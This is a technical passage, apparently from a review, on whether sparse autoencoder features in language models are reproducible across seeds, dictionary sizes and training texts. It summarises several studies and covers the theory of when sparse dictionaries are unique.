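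## Does repeating the training give the same features?

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If a second run with a different seed finds the same features, they don't depend on the initial weights, and researchers can reuse the labels they wrote for the first run. Otherwise, a finding about particular features may hold for only one run's dictionary.

### Matching two dictionaries

Feature 12 in one run needn't correspond to feature 12 in another, because reordering an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes. Researchers therefore match features by computing the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can be matched to the same one. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds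 the pairing with the highest total similarity.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose features a₁ and a₂ from one run have these cosines with b₁ and b₂ from another:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁. One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because that gives a higher total similarity (0.95 + 0.30) than the reverse pairing (0.10 + 0.75). With a cutoff of 0.7, the first method finds two matches and the second finds one. The choice of method rarely matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both on the same SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98 percent.

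The cutoff for counting two features as a match matters more. Suppose two runs cover the same plane with two perpendicular directions each, but the second pair is rotated by 45 degrees from the first. Each direction's best match in the other run then has a cosine of 0.71, so all the directions match at a cutoff of 0.7 and none match at 0.8.

Most studies count two features as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But about half of each direction's squared length can still be perpendicular to the other direction. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked whether matched features respond to the same text. For features in Pythia-70M SAEs that had a match in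 every other run, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best. Most matches therefore seem to be the same feature, at least in when they are active.

Some studies also compare encoder rows, and others report only an average cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average, the share of features with a decoder match, and the share that match on both encoder and decoder. These three measures can differ greatly for the same two SAEs.

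### How many features do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. Under this strict definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

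They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35 percent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

A feature found in only one run can still be meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. On average, though, features found in more runs were easier to interpret.

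Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as k increased, and rose with longer training. Lim and colleagues found an extreme effect of k in their SAEs for Pythia-70M, where the share of features with a match in both other runs was 64 percent at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and 3 percent at k = 256. At k = 256 most features were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16 percent had a match in both other runs. This model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features are hardly a sparse description.

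### Is high consistency attainable?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard test of an SAE, and that it can be high. Their score is the average cosine between one-to-one partners:

consistency = average of |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

where dᵢ is a decoder direction in one run and d′ᵢ is its partner in the other. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80.

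This doesn't contradict the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model, because an average cosine is not a share of features. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that 70 percent of pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.33. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, 83 percent of pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so a clear majority may well pass a cutoff of 0.7. But their dictionary was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different part of the model, and their features did not have to match on the encoder side. They also chose the training settings that gave each design its highest consistency, which is a fair way to show what is attainable but gives weaker evidence about the SAEs that people ordinarily use.

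Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active. The rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common. A language model rated the similarity of partners' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 when their cosine was above 0.58, and at 4.1 when it was between 0.34 and 0.58.

An experiment on synthetic data suggests one reason why runs differ. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80 true ones. The best-matching 80 features in a run had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the full dictionaries from two runs had an average cosine of only 0.77 with each other. Both runs had recovered nearly all the true features, and they differed in their 80 spare features.

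The two groups do disagree about which SAE design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while Song and colleagues found them more consistent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* and mention that it may arise because the SAEs had different numbers of features that are never active. Such features get little or no training, so nothing makes them match across runs. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many features that were almost never active, which lowered their average consistency.

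### Features that nearly always or almost never return

Comparing two runs shows only whether a feature reappeared once, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear. Each SAE had 16,384 features and k = 64. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

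On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs, but few features were near the average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs. About a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

GPT-5 could tell stable and unstable features apart with 88 percent accuracy from their descriptions alone. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to".

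Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by removing random features from it and measuring the change in explained variance and the model's loss. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones). Removing the unstable features still barely lowered explained variance and only modestly raised the loss, while removing the stable features did much more harm.

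This is reassuring for someone who wants to explain a model's typical behaviour, because the features that account for most of the prediction also appear in other runs. It is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because a feature that matters greatly on a few inputs can have almost no effect on an average over ordinary text.

Unlike interpretability scores, stability also distinguishes a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of the features was stable, but many still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues also found accurate descriptions in their experiments on such models.

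Estimating these rates requires many training runs, but Lim and colleagues predicted much of the result from a single run. They gave a simple classifier six statistics about each feature, such as how often and how strongly it is active. The classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although they had expected isolated features to be the easiest to find again.

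### Different directions in a shared region

A feature may be unstable because other runs find the same structure but divide it up differently. In the 45-degree example, all four directions count as unstable at a cutoff of 0.8, although both runs found the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the regions that unstable features occupy. They reconstructed one run's unstable features using the main directions along which another run's unstable features vary. This worked almost as well as using the first run's own main directions. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions worked nearly as well on another.

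However, the region is large. By their measure, unstable features spread over the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. A 460-dimensional subspace contains, on average, 60 percent of a random direction's squared length, so sharing such a region is much weaker evidence than sharing a plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data to check that the explanation could work. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs agreed fairly well on the plane. This shows that crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to make them unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues say that crowding may not explain every unstable feature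 in a language model. Whether any training method could identify the true directions in such a plane depends on mathematical conditions for uniqueness.

### Good reconstruction comes before repeatable features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than the reference, and at 25 million the difference was generally very small. The features needed much more data to converge. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a feature's partner, and "shared" means that both cosines also exceeded 0.7.

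| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would get a dictionary that looks finished but whose features were still changing. The percentage of features shared between runs should be compared with the percentage that two full-length runs would share, which is also well below 100 percent.

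These runs used different amounts of data but may have used the same seed. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries. One of these pairs is feature 2782 in both. With at least 16,000 features, this would almost never happen if the runs had started from independent weights, so they probably started from the same ones. The two features numbered 2782 also had an average cosine below 0.2 and different descriptions, so they may have little in common beyond their starting weights. If so, runs with separate seeds would agree even less than the table suggests.

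When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent.

### Can researchers make the runs agree?

One option is a different SAE design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same GPT-2 layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
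|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable, but ReLU SAEs explain less variance with the same number of active features. The ReLU SAE needs 91 active features to come close to the explained variance of a TopK SAE with 32. In the 2026 version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable partly because features switch on and off abruptly as their ranks change, which makes training more likely to settle on different solutions.

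Pooling keeps the TopK design but combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and nearly the same explained variance. On SAEBench, its interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but it did slightly worse at removing misleading cues. Some features became less stable during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling also achieves agreement by selecting features that reappear, so it would leave out a feature like the one for Supreme Court citations, however clear its meaning.

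Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for image models, restrict the directions a dictionary can contain. First, k-means, a standard clustering method, finds the centres of groups of similar activation vectors. Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction. Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries more stable.

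Brzozowski and Chung attribute the improvement to initialisation. The clustering gives the same centres in every run, and each decoder direction starts at one of them, so any two runs start with identical decoders. To separate this effect from that of the restriction, they also started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres. The table shows one minus the average cosine similarity between features paired one-to-one, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

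| SAE | Image model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, start from centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, start from centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start alone gave closer agreement than the full archetypal method. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs random starts, two runs moved closer together, but more slowly than runs of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK. The experiments used only pictures of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with a single set of training settings, so the restriction might still help elsewhere, though the original comparison can't show that it does.

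Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, so features may match across those SAEs partly because of the shared seed. The seed studies by Paulo and Belrose, Song, Gerasimov, Lim and their colleagues kept the training data in the same order across runs. Lim and colleagues think this makes runs easier to match. If so, fully independent runs would agree less than these studies report.

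Other remedies change the training itself. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, report both better stability and lower reconstruction error from small changes to the TopK design. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead tie each feature's encoder row e to its decoder direction d by requiring

e · d = 1

Requiring e · d = 1 makes the encoder return the correct strength a when the activation vector is exactly ad, ignoring offsets. To enforce this constraint, training adjusts a free vector v and computes e = v + (1 − v · d)d/‖d‖². On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with the constraint agreed more closely across seeds throughout training. The constraint also nearly eliminated features that are never active, which may explain part of the closer agreement.

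However, the constraint does not prevent absorption. In the earlier example, the absorbed "starts with S" feature already satisfies it, since (g − s) · g = 1, and the feature for "short" does too if its encoder row is √2s. Aligned training therefore allows the absorbed solution, and two runs that both learned it would count as agreeing perfectly.

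## Does a larger dictionary contain the features of a smaller one?

The seed studies compared dictionaries of equal size, but researchers usually have to choose that size without knowing how many underlying features a layer has. If SAEs recover those features, a larger dictionary should keep a smaller one's features and add more. In experiments, larger dictionaries keep some features but replace others with narrower ones.

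### Splitting and composition

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in their one-layer model. Their dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more. The distinction between letters and digits mattered for the model's predictions because the program that cuts text into tokens joins neighbouring digits, so a token made of digits is never followed by another one. The digit feature therefore raised the probability of digits coming next much less than the letter feature did.

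Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries combine similar features from that set into summary features. As dictionaries grew, features split into branches, but some also merged. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they still had no clear evidence that they had found the "true features" or all of them.

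Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate a different possibility, called composition, with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six units, one for each colour and each shape, describes a blue square with two active units. A dictionary of nine units, one for each combination, uses only one. Both reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, but the sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of nine, just as it favours absorption. A researcher using it would find a unit for "blue square" but none for "blue".

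Splitting and composition are hard to tell apart because both give a larger dictionary narrower features. The larger dictionary is closer to the underlying features under Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, but the smaller one is closer in the example of the coloured shapes.

The L1 penalty can also favour narrower features without limit. If two properties vary in strength from input to input, a dictionary with hundreds of directions spread between those of the two properties can closely match almost any mixture of them with a single active feature. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 units has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, splitting is not evidence that the network lacks the broader concept.

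The number of features can level off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on three simple logic tasks, which limits how many meaningful features they can have. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the feature count levelled off if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Parameter decomposition also left most of its available subcomponents unused in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

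### Testing for canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). They tested completeness by "stitching", or adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, adding it lowers the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already has that information, adding the feature counts it twice. For example, if the smaller SAE correctly reconstructs a property at strength 1, adding a duplicate gives strength 2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

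They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. Because there were too many combinations to test, they sorted features by cosine similarity. A feature from the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature direction in the smaller one was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma, and as a reconstruction feature otherwise. They chose these thresholds because adding features below them tended to lower the error, while adding features above them tended to raise it.

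Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent. One of the novel features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain most of the novel features, because 94 percent of features had a counterpart when the two SAEs were the same size.

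Reconstruction features can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues replaced the similar features in the smaller SAE with them. This almost always lowered L0, which suggests that the larger SAE represents much the same information with fewer active features. By adding novel features and swapping in reconstruction features, they could turn a dictionary of 768 features into one of 12,288 step by step. Some reconstruction features resembled several features in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

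"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE instead of on activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. It split the Albert Einstein feature into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the Android operating system feature into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

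The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. By chance, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The meta-SAE's units also resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on the model's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the units' directions with the most similar ones from that SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

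They also showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the units active for a feature and asked it to pick the feature's description from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options described random features, so knowing the general topic would often be enough. Most of Einstein's units would also fit Max Planck, so what distinguishes the two could lie in the 45 percent of variance that the meta-SAE doesn't explain. The result shows that many features share parts with others, but not that they consist entirely of those parts.

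Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. When they tested how well the best single feature could classify text, the effect of size differed across eight datasets. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compares SAEs with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, trained on a model that marks regions in medical images. The smallest dictionary had broad features and the largest had many that were never active, so the researchers chose 16. Leask and colleagues did not test very large SAEs, and their methods don't identify the right size in advance.

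### The case for atomic features

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) suggests another reading of these findings, in which the true features form a nested hierarchy that SAEs recover imperfectly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, developed a theory that allows for such hierarchies and predicts what larger dictionaries should contain. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model's vector for every input is exactly a sum of M features, called atoms, with at most K of them active. The atoms' directions must also be distinct enough that two different combinations of up to K atoms never give the same vector.

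They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no dictionary that describes every vector exactly can use fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with strengths that vary freely. It therefore doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, where a dictionary of nine units needs only one active unit instead of two. In that example, two colours never occur together, and blue and square always have the same relative strength. If that ratio varied, a single "blue square" unit could match only one value of it. However, an SAE only has to approximate its input, so adding units for many different ratios can still lower its loss.

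Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. It says that a small dictionary trained with the right sparsity will contain the atoms that are most common in its training data, and that a larger one will contain more of them. If pᵢ is the probability that atom i is active, and the atoms are numbered from most to least common, then a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

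pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. This requires each atom to occur sometimes without each of the others. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would then need a second word for "without the sidewalk", and the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" would serve them better.

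The guarantee is weak. If the probabilities fall in proportion to 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many atoms. Simulated SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guarantee requires. Peng and colleagues also prove a version for hierarchies, in which a broad "parent" atom is always active when a narrower "child" is. A large enough dictionary should have features that are active in the same places as the parent and features that are active in the same places as the child.

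The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
- Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both parents and children, even if the parents are missing at intermediate sizes.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. They increased k from 32 for the smallest SAEs to 128 for the largest.

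To test the first prediction, they matched the features of each dictionary one-to-one with those of every larger dictionary, and called a feature persistent if it had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all of them. The table also shows how many Gemini features had a partner in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed.

| Dictionary size | Partner with another seed, Gemini | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
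|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70 percent of the features at size 4,096 had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries. A smaller share persisted at size 32,768, but the Gemini figure was only six percentage points below the share of features that matched across seeds, so most of the loss at that size may come from unstable training and not from the change in dictionary size. More common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

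These rates are still well below what Peng and colleagues found when the theory's assumptions held. In synthetic data built from independent atoms, with the correct k, 94 to 96 percent of features persisted when compared by activation at a threshold of 0.8. In the embedding models, 60 and 66 percent persisted at size 4,096 by the same comparison, even with a looser threshold of 0.7.

Persistence alone would not show that features are atomic. The components found by principal component analysis can be mixtures, yet the method passes this test perfectly because a longer list of components always begins with the shorter one. The second prediction better distinguishes SAEs from principal component analysis. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE features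 had a partner in the other dictionary, compared with a median of 1 percent and a maximum of 15 percent for principal components.

To test the third prediction, they used labels with a known hierarchy, such as the first letter and first two letters of a word, a city's continent and country, and the biological classification of a species. For each label, they found the single feature that detected it best. Average F1 scores at every level of the hierarchy were highest at dictionary sizes of 65,536 or 131,072. Some parent features also disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows how often the best Gemini feature for words starting with "a" detected three groups of those words.

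| Dictionary size | k | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", features that combine several atoms. Suppose "pet" is always active with either "cat" or "dog". A dictionary with one feature learns a mixture of all three, which is active for every pet. A dictionary with two features learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so neither feature is active for every pet. A dictionary with three features can learn each atom separately.

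The same problem can arise if k is too small, since a single "pet plus cat" feature describes a cat with one active feature instead of two. When Peng and colleagues set k to 128 at every size, the parent features no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. However, setting k to 128 in the smaller dictionaries made their directions less persistent in five of six comparisons, such as a drop from 72.6 to 58.7 percent for Gemini at size 4,096.

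### How far do the two results conflict?

Both groups find that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they also asked different questions. Leask and colleagues asked how many features of a larger dictionary are missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues asked how many features of a smaller dictionary reappear in larger ones. Both numbers can be high if a larger dictionary keeps the old features and adds many new ones.

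The matching rules also differ. Leask and colleagues allowed several features to match the same one. When they compared the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 879 features in the larger dictionary had a match in the smaller one, which has only 768 features. One-to-one matching would therefore leave at least 111 of the 879 unmatched. If a feature had split in two, one-to-one matching would count it as persistent if either of the new features was similar enough to it.

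Researchers disagree about whether the features of large dictionaries are atomic. Leask and colleagues broke down the features of a large dictionary into those of a smaller one, and Peng and colleagues did the reverse. One feature in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary responds to both the word "transform" and the Transformers film franchise. They approximated its direction with 17 features from the largest dictionary, including separate ones for the word, the franchise and electrical transformers.

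Success in either direction doesn't show which features are basic. A "blue square" direction is the sum of "blue" and "square", but the three "blue" combinations also add up to three times "blue" plus an equal amount of each shape. The "transform" example is more persuasive because its parts represent unrelated concepts and activate on different texts. But Peng and colleagues used the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the atoms, so they could not test whether its features would divide further.

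Sparsity may explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty, which favors merging features even when the dictionary has room to keep them separate. L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features. By Peng and colleagues' account, such dictionaries may have too few active features to separate the atoms. This would fit Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that L0 is too low in most commonly used SAEs, but nobody has shown that a higher L0 would make the "Einstein" feature atomic.

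The results for embedding models also may not apply to the inner layers of a language model. An embedding summarises a finished text so that the text can be compared with others. A vector in the residual stream belongs to one token and also carries the intermediate results that later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, but their largest had about 65,000 features. A direct test would be to train much larger dictionaries on the same layer at several values of L0 and check whether the missing first-letter features return.

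### The choice of training text

The recovery principle concerns the atoms that are common in the SAE's training data, so a dictionary could miss a concept that the model uses if the concept is rare in that data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes such a case in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. It compares two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer. One used 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used the same amount of text from conversations with chatbots.

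They then tried to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", which is the difference between its average activation vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. The two SAEs were much closer on standard measures. On chat data, the Pile SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and the chat SAE 81 percent.

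The text used to train the SAE mattered even more than whether the model had been trained as a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chatbot with the Pile. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of harmful instructions in the Pile, which makes an SAE of this size unlikely to learn a feature for them. A much larger dictionary might include one, but training on suitable text is a more direct remedy. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

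Training text can also affect how many features match between SAEs trained with different seeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs learn unstable features from text unlike the model's own training data. They had models generate text from an empty prompt and trained SAEs on it. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 percent of these SAEs' features matched across two seeds, compared with 13 to 22 percent for SAEs trained on three instruction datasets. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text was clearly better than only one of the three datasets.

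Across five other models, SAEs trained on web text from the Pile always had more matching features than those trained on the model's own text, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 11 percent with the Pile and 9 percent with generated text. Unfamiliar text may make features less stable, but replacing web text with the model's own did not solve the problem. Cho and colleagues think that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned, and that their generated text began with too narrow a range of first words.

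## Could there be a single correct set of features?

SAE dictionaries change with the seed, size and training text. This may be because training fails to find the right features, or because there is no single right set. Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians studied a simpler version of this problem. They asked when a vector has only one sparse description in a given dictionary, and when a collection of vectors has only one dictionary that describes them sparsely. The answers depend on how much the dictionary's directions overlap, how many are active at once and how varied the data are.

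### When a vector has only one sparse description

Suppose the dictionary D is known, and two different lists of activations, z and z′, each with at most k active features, give the same vector. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k active features. This can happen only if some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, which means that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The size of the smallest dependent set is the dictionary's spark. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two lists with k or fewer active features give the same vector. For example, a dictionary with directions for "blue", "square" and their sum, "blue square", has a spark of 3. Descriptions with one feature are unique, but if two are allowed, a blue square can be described either as "blue" plus "square" or as "blue square" alone.

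*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody has a practical way to do it for a large dictionary. Coherence is easier to compute. It is written μ and equals the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Suppose a weighted sum of 2k directions is zero, and c is the largest weight. Along that weight's direction, the other 2k − 1 terms must cancel c, but each contributes at most μc. They cannot cancel it if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, so descriptions are unique whenever

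k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

One of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound says that the coherence of n directions in m dimensions is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is about 0.020 here. The guarantee therefore covers at most 24 active features, and only if the directions are perfectly spread. Many SAEs use more than 24, and Korznikov and colleagues used 160 on this model. If the directions were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.13, and the guarantee would cover 4 active features. A single pair with a cosine of 0.74, like the features for "the" and "whose", reduces it to 1.

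A dictionary that fails this sufficient condition may still give unique descriptions. Coherence depends only on the most closely aligned pair of features, even if those two never occur together. With random directions, any 2,304 are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 2,305 and exact descriptions are unique for up to 1,152 active features. The limit for a learned dictionary could lie anywhere between the coherence bound and 1,152.

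### Allowing for reconstruction error

Exact uniqueness is of limited use for SAEs, which only approximate their inputs. Two very different lists of features might give almost the same vector. The restricted isometry property excludes this by requiring that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every z with at most 2k active features. Applied to the difference between two descriptions, it means that different descriptions must give noticeably different vectors. If both reconstruct the input to within a distance ε, they are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. For two features with a cosine of 0.74, switching from one to the other at strength 1 changes z by a squared length of 2 but changes the vector by only 0.52, so δ must be at least 0.74.

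Random directions usually have this property if the space is large enough. According to Shi and colleagues, if a search procedure looks for the sparsest description, the required number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. If a single linear map must recover every combination, the required number grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. An SAE's single-pass encoder may miss a description that a slower search would find.

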